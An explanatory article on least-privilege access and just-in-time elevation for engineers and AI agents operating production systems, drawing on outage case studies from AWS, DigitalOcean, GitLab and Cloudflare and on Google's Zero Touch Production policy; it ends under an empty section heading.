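# Least-privilege access and just-in-time elevation for people and AI agents who operate production systems

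## How access to production systems is granted, limited and withdrawn

Least privilege is the principle that an operator of a computer system should hold only the permissions the current job needs. Just-in-time (JIT) elevation applies this principle by giving the operator little access at first, granting more on request when a task calls for it, and automatically withdrawing the extra access after a limited time. Both matter most in production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. The operators who inspect or change production are usually engineers, but increasingly they are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Operators need powerful access to do their work, but that access also determines how much damage a single mistake can do, which engineers call the blast radius.

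### From identity to scope

Suppose an online shop's orders database freezes and the on-call engineer has to restart it. She logs in to her own account, which is her identity. The system determines what she may do by looking up the permissions the company has granted to that account.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one authorised operation on one resource. Restarting the orders database, deleting it, and restarting the payments database therefore require three separate permissions.

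Companies usually grant permissions in named bundles called roles, which an operator can hold permanently or take on temporarily. The shop might have a database administrator role that lets its holder restart, resize, reconfigure, back up and delete every database the company runs. The engineer needs only one of those permissions tonight but gets all of them with the role.

Her command is sent with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. The database checks the credential, not who typed the command, so a script or an agent that holds a copy can do whatever she can do. The scope of a credential or role is the set of actions and resources it covers.

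An access rule sets the scope of access in a few lines of text. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists four parts of a rule on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform: the identity, the resource, the actions, and an effect that is either "allow" or "deny". A narrow rule for the engineer would allow her role to restart the orders database. AWS also accepts wildcards, which are asterisks that stand for everything in a category. If an asterisk replaces the database action in her rule, she can also delete the orders database, and if a second one replaces the database's name, she can delete every database.

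### Why organisations settled for broad roles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper is a tutorial, and the rule is one of its eight design principles for computers that many people share. The first benefit it lists is that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, though security people now mostly invoke it against intruders. The paper adds that the rule makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold the misused privilege and need examining.

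Another of their eight principles helps to explain why practice drifted away from least privilege. They argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because legitimate users report a rule that wrongly refuses them, while a fault that leaves access open can go unnoticed in normal use. The same difference weakens least privilege from day to day. An engineer who lacks a permission she needs (an under-grant) complains within minutes, but a permission she doesn't need (an over-grant) may cause no trouble for years. Administrators hear only about under-grants, so they learn to avoid those.

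*Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (Windley, 2025) notes that traditional access lists and roles are static, so somebody has to update them by hand whenever people change jobs or leave. Fitting them to each task would mean doing that several times a day for every engineer. *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (Sinclair and Smith, 2008) draws on conversations with technologists in finance, health care and other industries, and describes organisations that granted broad access instead. One senior security manager thought it impossible for any group of staff to write down all the access that a real business needs. Several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's records, because wrongly refusing access could lead to a death. In a power-grid control room, anyone could do anything, because obtaining authorisation would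 take too long in an emergency.

Sinclair and Smith also found that people who are granted too little access to do their jobs share passwords or copy data into unsupervised tools, which leaves the organisation with broad access it has no record of. At an oil refinery where the rules required a password to enter the control room, someone had written the password on the door. This evidence consists of anonymous anecdotes from people who could get into trouble for admitting them, so it shows how access widens but not how often. Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, concluded that organisations are "simply too chaotic" for a perfect system, and that a good one tolerates some violations by people acting in good faith.

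Software also ends up with more access than it needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe developers who write wildcards into access rules to get a program running sooner, and rules that start out tight but loosen because nobody revises them when the cloud provider splits old permissions into finer ones. One task-list application in their collection had five small functions working on a single database table. All five held the same six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

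Most organisations adopted broad roles as a reasonable compromise. An administrator grants a person all the access they might need over a year of varied work, because nobody could re-provision that person for every task. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells authorisation software, describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid blocking work.

### Standing privilege and elevation on request

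Standing privilege is access that an operator holds all the time, whether or not they are using it. If the shop's engineer holds the administrator role this way, it is active while she restarts the orders database, but also while she sleeps, writes documentation, or tests a script on what she believes is a practice copy.

With just-in-time (JIT) elevation, an operator's everyday identity might let her read logs and little else. When a database freezes, she requests the administrator role and gives her reason for needing it. A colleague or a program approves or refuses the request, and any access granted expires automatically. The ideas behind JIT elevation are older than the name. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder also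 recommended locks that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open them.

Access is hard to withdraw from someone who is using it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting the person finish may be unacceptable, while cutting them off may cause serious disruption. A time limit fixes in advance when access ends, but that moment may be a bad one. An engineer whose hour runs out halfway through a repair may leave the database in a worse state than she found it. Withdrawal also does not take effect immediately. Parkinson and colleagues note that a revocation takes time to spread through a system, that components may keep copies of a token, and that commands already sent will still complete.

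Privileged access management (PAM) is the set of tools and rules that issue, record and withdraw powerful access. Without it, an administrator would have to be awake at two in the morning to add an engineer to a group, and remember to remove her at three. The PAM products for agents described by Parkinson and colleagues grant a time-limited elevation automatically, grant it after approval, or refuse it, depending on the role or on how sensitive the resource is. After an incident, the company can use the PAM record to look up who held which role, when, and for what stated reason. Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the normal route and that someone audits afterwards.

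### Number, time and width

Access control can reduce how many operators hold a powerful role, how long they hold it, and how much the role allows. Discussions of just-in-time elevation often fail to distinguish these, and a made-up example helps to separate them. A company has 20 engineers, who all hold the administrator role for all 168 hours of the week. In a typical week, they need it for 30 one-hour tasks.

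| Arrangement | Privileged hours per week | Worst slip possible in any one of those hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers hold the administrator role permanently | 20 × 168 = 3,360 | Deleting every database |
| 5 engineers hold it permanently | 5 × 168 = 840 | Deleting every database |
| 30 one-hour elevations to the administrator role | 30 × 1 = 30 | Deleting every database |
| 30 one-hour elevations to a role that can only restart the orders database | 30 × 1 = 30 | Restarting the orders database at a bad moment |

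Moving from permanent access to elevation cuts privileged hours by a factor of 112. It does not reduce the damage possible within each remaining hour, because the engineer still receives the whole role. Only the change in the last row, which narrows the role, reduces the damage a mistake can do. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal for time-limited access has the same limitation. It limits how long access is exposed, but not the harm done in that time, since data can leak in seconds. For actions that cannot be undone, they would either forbid the permission or require approval for each use.

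The drop from 3,360 hours to 30 also somewhat overstates how much JIT elevation reduces the risk of accidents. A thief can use a stolen credential at any hour of the week, so all 3,360 hours count towards the risk of theft, but engineers cause accidents only while they are working. If each of the 20 works a 40-hour week, they spend 800 hours working with the role active, including 30 on tasks that need it under either arrangement. Elevation removes the other 770 hours, in which a command meant for a test system could have reached a production database. That reduction is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop an engineer who is properly elevated and in a hurry from typing the wrong name.

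### How much granted access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that organisations rarely achieve least privilege, citing one vendor's analysis across several clouds in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Their reference leads, through a Microsoft announcement of 30 March 2023, to the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, so the figure was more than three and a half years old when they cited it. Microsoft based it on over 500 risk assessments covering AWS, Google Cloud and its own Azure, and was selling a product to fix the problem at the time of the report.

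The 1% figure has several causes. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, so part of the gap between permissions granted and used comes from abandoned accounts, which a company can close. More than half of the identities were what Microsoft calls super admins, people or programs with access to all permissions and all resources. Microsoft also counted over 40,000 grantable permissions on the main cloud platforms, and an account that held 10,000 and used 100 of them would be busy but still score 1%. The figure is good evidence that companies grant access in bulk, but much weaker evidence of how many permissions an active engineer could lose without noticing.

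Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) repeated the analysis with 2023 data on 209 million identities and found that 2% of permissions were in use. Half of the 51,000 permissions it counted were high-risk. On 1 November 2025, Microsoft retired the product that had found those identities, following the final schedule that Dadzie (2025) gave customers in *Important change announcement*.

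None of the newer studies measures quite the same thing. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 680,000 cloud identities, 99% of which had excessive permissions. That figure includes every identity with at least one excess permission.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta's July 2026 study is the most open about its method. They took 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand, and compared the permissions each application held with those its code appeared to use. These permissions belong to software, not people. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, while the code required 1,896, or about 0.35% as many. These totals don't describe a typical application, because 184 applications with wildcards in their lists of allowed actions account for roughly 98% of the permissions granted. The median application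 held 9 permissions and needed 1, and 47.7% of the applications held more than they needed. The count of required permissions may be a little low, because only 21 of 31 functions kept working as before when the researchers deployed five of the applications on real AWS with trimmed permissions.

*96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), which the data-security company Cyera produced jointly with Oso, covers 2.4 million human workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. The permissions are for business applications such as customer databases, not cloud infrastructure. The headline figure is hard to interpret because the two companies explain it differently. Oso says workers use less than 4% of the access they have. Cyera says only 4 in 100 workers do anything at all in most applications, and that those who do use 17% of their permissions. These are different measures, so the 4%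 cannot refer to both. Oso's definition of use is also lenient, because it counts a permission as fully used when someone who can read 500 sales records opens one.

The exact percentage is uncertain, but all these measurements indicate that far more access is granted than used. Some unused permissions are still necessary, however. The shop's engineer may restart the orders database only twice a year, so a 90-day audit could easily list that permission as unneeded, and removing it would leave her unable to restart the database in an emergency. Access that is essential but rarely used is the strongest case for JIT elevation, which lets her obtain the permission when she needs it instead of holding it all the time.

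### Two questions about agents

Most of these arrangements developed around human habits. Cyera argues that unused permissions have done little harm so far because people are slow, follow routines and use only a small part of their access, whereas an agent that inherits an employee's access inherits all of it and works without pause. Cyera's data describe workers, so its claim about agents is a prediction. But an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so it could use standing privileges when a person would be asleep.

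One remedy is to give the agent its own account, separate from its user's, and to keep that account's permissions narrow. But a general-purpose agent's needs change with each request. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The task requires two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. A token that only allowed reading that one repository would suit the task, but would be too limited if the user then asked the agent to repair some code. The company can grant broad access and accept that it exceeds what many tasks require, or grant narrow access and have a person approve each extension. People who want to get on with their work are likely to approve these requests generously.

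Can an organisation give an AI agent only the permissions its task needs when the task may not be clear until the agent is partway through it? And does having a person read a justification and approve temporary access still work when the requester is an agent that requests access all day?

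## Outages in which an operator's permanent access widened a mistake

Both questions assume that temporary access prevents accidents. An AWS outage on Christmas Eve 2012 is good evidence that it can, because a developer with permanent access deleted production data without meaning to touch production. Three outages in 2017 show the limits of that protection.

### The AWS load balancer outage of December 2012

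A load balancer spreads incoming requests across a group of servers. AWS rents out load balancers through its Elastic Load Balancing (ELB) service. Separate management software, the control plane, sets up the load balancers and adjusts them as traffic rises and falls. To do this, it needs what AWS calls state data, including which servers are behind each load balancer.

AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) says the outage began at 12:24 PM Pacific time, when a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process against the production state data for the US-East region, deleting part of it. The developer, one of very few people with access to that environment, did not notice the mistake.

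For the first few hours the symptoms were confusing. The load balancers kept passing requests to servers, since they didn't need the missing data for that. Customers could create and manage new load balancers, but often got errors when they tried to manage existing ones. The AWS team spent a couple of hours on these errors, puzzled that some management requests succeeded while others failed.

Meanwhile, whenever a customer changed a load balancer's settings, or its traffic required more or less capacity, the control plane misconfigured it because the data was incomplete. Applications that relied on it then slowed down or returned errors. Engineers discovered the missing data only when they examined these degraded load balancers. At 5:02 PM, more than four and a half hours after the deletion, they switched off several of the control plane's workflows, including those that adjust capacity,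 to prevent more load balancers from breaking. At its peak the fault affected 6.8% of running load balancers. The rest still worked, but customers could not change them and they could not scale up to handle extra traffic.

Netflix used hundreds of load balancers, and only a handful failed on Christmas Eve, but the failure disrupted many TV-connected devices in the United States, Canada and Latin America, according to Engadget's *Netflix clues viewers in on Christmas Eve service outage* (2012).

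The team wanted to restore the data to its state just before 12:24 PM and then add the changes made since. Their first method ran for several hours and produced nothing usable. Another restored the data at 2:45 AM on 25 December, and by 5:40 AM they had merged in the later changes and checked the result. They turned the workflows back on slowly to avoid disturbing healthy load balancers. Almost all the affected load balancers were working by 10:30 AM, and AWS declared the service normal at 12:05 PM, nearly 24 hours after the deletion.

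### Why approval for each use would have prevented the deletion

AWS normally blocks all access to production data. The ELB service had made an exception for a few developers, who were running some operational processes by hand while AWS worked on automating them. These developers should have needed approval each time they used the access, but AWS found that someone had wrongly made it persistent, giving them a standing privilege. AWS corrected the setting, and any access to production ELB data now requires approval through change management, its process for reviewing changes in advance. AWS said this requirement "would have prevented" the deletion.

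AWS did not explain its reasoning, but it is easy to infer. People request access only when they think they need it. This developer did not intend to change production data, so would not have requested access to it. Without an approved request, the developer would have had no permission, and the process would have failed when it tried to delete anything.

In this argument, refusing access by default would have protected the production data regardless of an approver's judgment, because no request would have reached an approver. An error message about production data would also have alerted the developer within seconds that the process was aimed at the wrong place. Instead, the process ran without an error, and the team needed hours to find out what had happened.

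The argument depends on the developer having no approved access at that moment. These developers ran maintenance on production by hand, so they would have held approved access for some of their working hours. In the earlier example, 20 engineers need the administrator role for 30 of their 800 working hours a week, so elevation would stop about 96% of stray commands if those were spread evenly over working hours. The real share is probably lower, because a developer is most likely to confuse a test copy with production while working on both, which is also when an approval is most likely to be active. Longer approvals leave more time for such a mistake. AWS described the new approval as "per-incident", and an incident can last all day.

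AWS had already restricted access to a very small group of people, but that had not been enough. The company has continued to rely on approval. After a brief interruption in December 2025, which Amazon attributed to a misconfigured role, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

### Intended and unintended access to production

AWS's reasoning works because the developer did not mean to be in production. Three outages in early 2017 show how far it applies to other accidents. The companies affected described them in DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th 2017 Outage* (2017), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) and GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

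| Outage | Immediate cause | Duration | Data lost | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean, 5 April 2017 | A test process with production credentials deleted the main database | 4 hours 56 minutes | None | Less access to the database for certain actions |
| Amazon S3, 28 February 2017 | An operator's command removed too many servers | 4 hours 17 minutes | None reported | A tool that removes servers more slowly and stops at a safe minimum |
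| GitLab, 31 January 2017 | An engineer deleted files on the wrong database server | About 18 hours | About 6 hours of changes | Working backups and clearer labels on servers |

In the DigitalOcean outage and the 2012 AWS outage, nobody intended the process to touch production. A system that refuses production access unless someone requests it can stop accidents like these. The S3 and GitLab operators did intend to work in production and had good reasons, so an approver would have granted them access, and they could then have made the same mistakes. The S3 operator chose the wrong amount, and the GitLab operator chose the wrong target. To prevent errors like these, a company has to restrict what operators can do once they have access, through a narrower scope or limits in the tools.

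These cases cannot show how common each kind of accident is. Companies publish accounts of outages, and a blocked command doesn't cause one, so the public record contains few of the mistakes that temporary access prevents. AWS wrote in its 2012 account that the same protection had prevented this sort of problem in its other services, but gave no number.

### Test software with production credentials

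DigitalOcean rents out virtual servers, which customers control through a web panel or an API. On the morning of 5 April 2017, alerts showed that both had stopped working, and within three minutes engineers found that the company's primary database was gone. An engineer had mistakenly configured an automated testing process with production credentials. Customers' existing servers kept running during the outage, but nobody could create new ones or manage those they had.

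DigitalOcean did not explain why a test would delete a database, but GitHub's *Today's Outage*, an account of an earlier accident of the same kind, suggests a likely reason. GitHub's test suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run so that each test began from a known state. This is sensible on a test machine, but an engineer upgrading the system made a configuration error that pointed the test suite at production.

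AWS's remedy only partly fits the DigitalOcean case. If every use of production credentials had required a request, nobody would have made one for a routine test. But a live service needs its database at all hours and can't wait for a person to approve each connection, so some program has to hold a standing credential. DigitalOcean did not disclose whose credentials the test process used. If they belonged to the live service, making engineers' access temporary would not have helped, because the test process would still have had working credentials.

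Separating test systems from production is a more direct solution. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends running tests in a separate environment with its own credentials, so that a mistake in writing or running a test cannot affect production. GitHub planned to go further and make its production machines unreachable from the test machine, so that the test software could do no harm even with a valid production password.

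DigitalOcean promised to drastically reduce access to its primary system "for certain actions". This seems to mean narrowing what operators and programs can do there, since the company did not mention time limits or approval. Such a change would help even if a test process obtained the live service's credentials again, because a service that manages virtual servers has to read and update records constantly but has little need to delete the whole database.

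### Operators with a good reason to be in production

S3 is Amazon's storage service, and many websites and other AWS services keep their files in it. On 28 February 2017, an authorised member of the S3 team was helping to find out why its billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, the team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem used in billing. They entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than they intended.

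Some of those servers supported two other subsystems. One was the index, which records where S3 keeps every object in the region and which S3 needs to read, list, store or delete anything. The other allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than the team expected. Customers could read files again from 12:26 PM, but storing new ones did not return to normal until 1:54 PM. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the tool it used depended on S3.

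Requiring the team member to request access would probably have made no difference. The request could have truthfully said that billing was slow and that the playbook called for removing some servers. An approver would have had no reason to refuse, because the mistake came later, when the team member typed the command. AWS did not report whether this person's access was permanent or temporary, and its remedies did not change who could run the command.

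GitLab's engineer also needed the access he was using, and the repair required the command that caused the damage. In 2017 GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran its website on one primary database, with a secondary server that kept a copy and could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load, partly from spam, caused the secondary to fall so far behind that copying stopped. To restart copying, engineers had to delete the secondary's data directory and copy everything again from the primary.

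They deleted the directory, but the copying program hung without a useful error message. They changed the primary's connection settings and restarted the primary, but the program still hung. It was waiting silently for the primary to begin sending data, which was normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation explained this clearly. At about 11:30 PM UTC, an engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to remove the directory again, but he ran the command on the primary by mistake.

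GitLab (2017) reported in its first account, published the next day, that the two servers' names, db1 and db2, differed by one character. Earlier that night, at around 11 PM his time, the engineer had said he was going to sign off because it was getting late, but he stayed because of the copying problem. He noticed his mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of the database's 300 gigabytes remained.

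The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It lost no code, which it stored separately. None of its five methods of backup and replication was working reliably. One of them, a daily copy of the database, had been failing because it used the wrong version of the backup program, and a mail server had rejected the warnings to staff. The team restored the database from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, they would have had to use an automatic snapshot and lose almost 24 hours of changes.

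GitLab has since introduced temporary access for much of its production work, using a tool called Teleport. *Feedback issue for Teleport for rollout* described the aim as reducing the number of people with continuous access to production. Under *Database Access via Teleport*, an engineer who wants to use a production database links to an issue or support ticket as the reason and waits for a reviewer. Permission to read the main databases is separate from permission to change them, and access expires after 12 hours.

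These rules would stop an engineer who opened a production database by accident, but they would have done much less to stop the engineer in 2017, who had a fault to repair. About six hours passed between the snapshot and the deletion, so a 12-hour approval could have covered the whole evening. GitLab also exempts some of the people who most often have a good reason to be in production. *Accessing the Rails Console as an SRE* allows site reliability engineers, who keep the service running, to open a command console on the live application without approval. That exemption is reasonable in an emergency, but it leaves experienced staff with a standing privilege.

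### Limits on what an operator can do once inside

After the S3 outage, AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS also began checking its other operational tools for similar safeguards, and brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts, which would limit the effects of a failure and make recovery faster.

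A narrower role might also have helped, if AWS could have limited the operator to the servers that billing used. But access rules usually list actions and resources, not quantities, so an operator who is allowed to remove any one of a hundred servers can remove them all. Removing another server is safe only if enough others are still running, so the check has to be in software that can count them.

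At GitLab, the obvious narrow role, limited to the secondary server, would have prevented the deletion but also blocked the repair, because the engineers had to change settings on the primary and restart it. They needed permission to reconfigure the primary but not to delete its files. This is hard to arrange when people log in to a server and type commands. Barrett and colleagues point out that such a session gives the operator access to a very large set of operations, which are difficult to restrict or audit.

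They recommend replacing it with small functions that each do one job, so that a company can permit only the functions a task requires. For example, GitLab could have had a function for rebuilding the secondary server that checked which server was the primary and refused to delete anything there, even if a tired engineer had entered the wrong name. Google has pursued this idea by having people change production through software instead of directly, partly because people make ordinary slips. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) lists typos, paste errors and using the wrong terminal window.

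A tool that limits what operators can do also has to check the right things. On 6 February 2025, an operator at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service. Using an internal tool for disabling abusive content, the operator disabled the gateway that handles every R2 request instead of the reported site. According to Cloudflare (2025), all R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, although stored data survived. The operator was supposed to be using the tool, and it allowed a much narrower set of actions than a command line. But nobody had configured it to recognise Cloudflare's own accounts and refuse to disable their services.

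Cloudflare added that check, and planned to restrict unusual disabling actions to a smaller group of senior operators and to require a second person's approval for each one. Approving each action lets the second person check which service will be disabled, and the R2 gateway would probably have looked wrong. Someone approving elevation would have seen only a request for access to handle a phishing report, which would have been truthful and unremarkable. Approval can therefore catch a wrong target if the approver reviews the action itself and the request identifies the target clearly enough for them to recognise it.

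The same outage also shows a drawback of narrow access. Engineers identified the cause at 08:42 UTC, but the usual tool for turning the gateway back on depended on R2 and was not working. The on-call engineer had to ask an operations team with deeper access for help at 08:49, and that team began work at 08:57. Service recovered at 09:13, so more than half of the outage came after the engineers knew the cause. A company that narrows everyday access needs a quick way to reach people with broader access, and it must not depend on the system that has failed.

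Six weeks later, Cloudflare engineers made the opposite mistake, changing a development system when they meant to change production. They were replacing the credentials that the R2 gateway uses to reach its storage, which involved creating new credentials, installing them in the gateway and then deleting the old ones. They left out the option that specifies production, so the command installed the new credentials in a development copy of the gateway (Jones, 2025, *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*). They then deleted the old ones, which the live gateway was still using. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, every attempt to store data failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read it.

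Restricting access to production would not have stopped that first command, because it never reached production. The engineers had a legitimate reason to delete the old credentials, so an approver would probably have allowed the deletion. They left out the same option again while trying to fix the problem, which suggests that asking people to be more careful is a weak remedy. Cloudflare now requires engineers to replace these credentials through a release tool that makes sure the environment is set correctly. They must also confirm from the logs that the live service is using the new credentials before deleting the old ones.

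GitLab focused mainly on recovery. It repaired and monitored its backups, began taking snapshots every hour instead of every day, and set out to make each server's command prompt show more clearly which machine an engineer was using. The company said it preferred this to stopping production engineers from running certain commands. It argued that a safer delete command would protect only against that one mistake, while data can be lost in many other ways, such as disk corruption.

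DigitalOcean's outage supports GitLab's emphasis on recovery. Both companies lost a primary database, but DigitalOcean kept a copy that deliberately lagged behind the original, so it could restore everything from before the deletion. It lost no data, but its customers could not manage their servers for nearly five hours while the data was copied back. Good backups limit how much data a mistake destroys, but they do not prevent the outage, so they are a poor reason to let a test process or a tired engineer keep permission to delete the main database.

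## Google's rule that production changes go through software, not people

Google removes almost all of its engineers' direct access to production, instead of just limiting its scope or duration. Czapiński and Wolafka presented this policy, Zero Touch Production, in October 2019 at SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers. It permits a change to production only if automation makes it, software validates it beforehand, or an operator makes it through audited break-glass access.

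Part of the case for the policy is Google's size. If each on-call team has 14 engineers, 100 services give 1,400 people access that could cause a major outage. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing one by mistake, the chance that at least one person does is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, for a single team, but more than 75% for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats people's mistakes as independent. But it shows why a risk that one team could reasonably ignore might matter to a company with a hundred teams.

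In one of Google's scenarios, an engineer writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data. A mistake in a wildcard makes the script affect every machine and delete other data as well. Nobody has reviewed the script and nothing limits its speed, so the damage is immediate. Like the operator in the Amazon S3 outage, this engineer has a good reason to be in production, so an approver would probably have granted access.

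### One change, from edit to rollback

Suppose the online shop's engineer wants its web servers to wait longer for a reply from the orders database. With direct access, she would log in to each server, edit the configuration file that contains this setting and restart the web server program. Barrett and colleagues describe a safer way to make this kind of change.

She starts by editing a copy of the file in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version. A colleague reviews the exact edit. Neither needs access to production for this, because nothing there has changed yet.

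After she submits the reviewed edit, software applies it to production. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Push-On-Submit* (Mussmann, 2015) describes a Google system that does this automatically for configuration changes, generally with no person involved. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the automation first sends the file to a few servers, known as canaries, and checks that they are healthy. It then gradually sends the file to the rest and keeps checking.

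The automation needs permission to change the servers, and Barrett and colleagues show how to keep that permission narrow. A small program on each server can accept a new configuration file, check that it makes sense and restart the web server, but do nothing else. The server can also require a signed token from a separate rate limiter before it accepts the file. If a bug made the automation send the file to every server at once, the rate limiter would still issue tokens slowly. The rate limiter's code is independent of the automation's, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

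If the canaries fail, the rollout can stop while most servers still have the old setting. The engineer then restores the earlier version of the file and sends it out the same way. This works well for a setting but can't bring back deleted data. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some emergency rollbacks need steps that no tool includes. For those, they suggest giving an administrator more freedom under extra restrictions, such as a colleague's approval for each command and connections only to the relevant machines.

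Whether a change is safe can depend on what else is happening in production. Czapiński and Wolafka therefore recommend a central safety-check system that other software queries before acting. It can block the shutdown of a service that customers are using, or prevent several maintenance programs from rebooting too many machines at once. Schulman and Perot (2018) described such a system at Google. They argued for centralizing the checks because incidents with completely different causes had followed common patterns, such as a command matching more machines than intended.

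### Running a command without direct access

Some tasks, such as immediately stopping a malfunctioning program, cannot be expressed as an edit to a file. For these cases, Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a proxy, a program between the engineer and the production system. Except in an emergency, the production system accepts administrative commands only from the proxy, so the engineer has no credential that works on it directly.

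Google's Tool Proxy works with the command-line tools that engineers already used. To stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front. The proxy logs the request and checks a policy to see whether the engineer belongs to a group that may use the tool. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone in a second group to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the output.

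The approver sees the command itself, not just a request for access, as with the approvals Cloudflare planned for unusual disabling actions. Barrett and colleagues say approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the request is for one small, well-defined action.

The approver still has to notice the mistake. The book's sample policy lets administrators run the Borg tool with any options once a lead approves, so a command that selected too many jobs would satisfy the policy, and only the lead could stop it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may also hesitate to refuse a manager, or a colleague standing at their desk. They advise companies not to build an approval system until they are sure people can say no.

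*How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes proxies that run safe commands, such as listing how much capacity a service is using, without approval. Risky commands, such as deleting data or shutting down a service, need a second person. If the proxy isn't enough, engineers can fall back on just-in-time elevation by requesting temporary membership of a production role, typically for less than a day, with a justification and an approver. Google says that proxies have largely removed the need for these grants, and it audits the grants to find out which tools are missing.

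Google had not finished this work by June 2024. Many services used the strictest controls, but others needed more time because they had unusual requirements. A few low-level infrastructure teams could also still log in to machines with someone else's authorisation. Both people and programs can call a proxy, and Google now has a control layer for AI agents too.

### What the 13% estimate measures

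Google estimated the benefit of Zero Touch Production from its postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, used them to classify a sample of postmortems, and extrapolated the findings to all postmortems. It estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of in-scope outages. They say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the policy, but give neither amount.

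The talk and the book don't make clear which outages the 13% is a share of. The talk refers to "all outages in scope", while the book refers to "all Google-evaluated outages". If the scope excluded outages unrelated to production changes, such as hardware failures, the share of all Google's outages would be lower than 13%.

The estimate also depends on judgments about what would have happened in past outages, not on a comparison of outage rates before and after Google adopted the policy. It combines outages that the policy would have prevented with those it would only have made less severe, and it subtracts nothing for outages caused by automation or repairs delayed by waiting for approval. It also doesn't separate the effects of proxies, safety checks and rate limits, so a smaller company can't use it to decide which to build first.

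Still, 13% may seem low for a policy that covers every production change. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, new versions of programs triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. The figure may be low because Google already released some of these changes through software, and a faulty change can pass through an approved route. This is a guess, because the published breakdown doesn't separate manual releases from automated ones.

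### Slower repairs and the cost of the tools

An engineer who could once have fixed a fault directly may now have to wait for a review, a gradual rollout or an approver. Barrett and colleagues accept that waiting for authorisation can reduce productivity. For emergencies, they recommend limiting break-glass access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, and testing it regularly so that it works when needed.

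The new tools can also fail, as Cloudflare found when its usual repair tool depended on the storage service that was down. Czapiński and Wolafka planned for this. If the approval service is unavailable, an engineer can ask the team that runs it for help, or request to act alone and give a justification, which would probably alert security staff. If the proxy is unavailable, the engineer can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access.

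Engineers under pressure may start to use break-glass access for routine work. Barrett and colleagues suggest that each team review the previous week's uses at its regular meeting. A colleague is well placed to judge whether the emergency was real, and repeated use for the same task suggests that the normal tools lack something. Czapiński and Wolafka also propose counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

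Google requires another person's approval for break-glass access to its most critical services, accepting some delay even in an emergency. The exception is a lockout, when the normal ways in have stopped working. Google keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware. The talk doesn't include repair times, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit these delays cancel out.

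The other practical objection is the amount of engineering work required. Palatin and Beyer, in *Prodspec and Annealing*, write that Google had begun to outgrow its simple automation by 2013, because each service needed complex update logic. Google has worked on the replacement since 2015. Few companies could take on that much work, and the talk's arithmetic suggests that a company with one team of 14 has much less to gain. In Google's *Automation with Pierre Palatin*, Palatin warns against spending two quarters of work on automation that saves a week. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk, describes engineers touching production daily even at companies with strong security programmes.

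A small company can still adopt parts of the policy with little work. Google's book recommends proxies for existing systems because a company can add them without rewriting those systems. Barrett and colleagues' narrow program for updating a web server can be a short script that uses a standard feature of the remote login software most servers already run. Requiring a second person to review a production script takes even less work, though the Atlassian outage described below shows how much a reviewer can miss.

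### Privilege that moves into the pipeline

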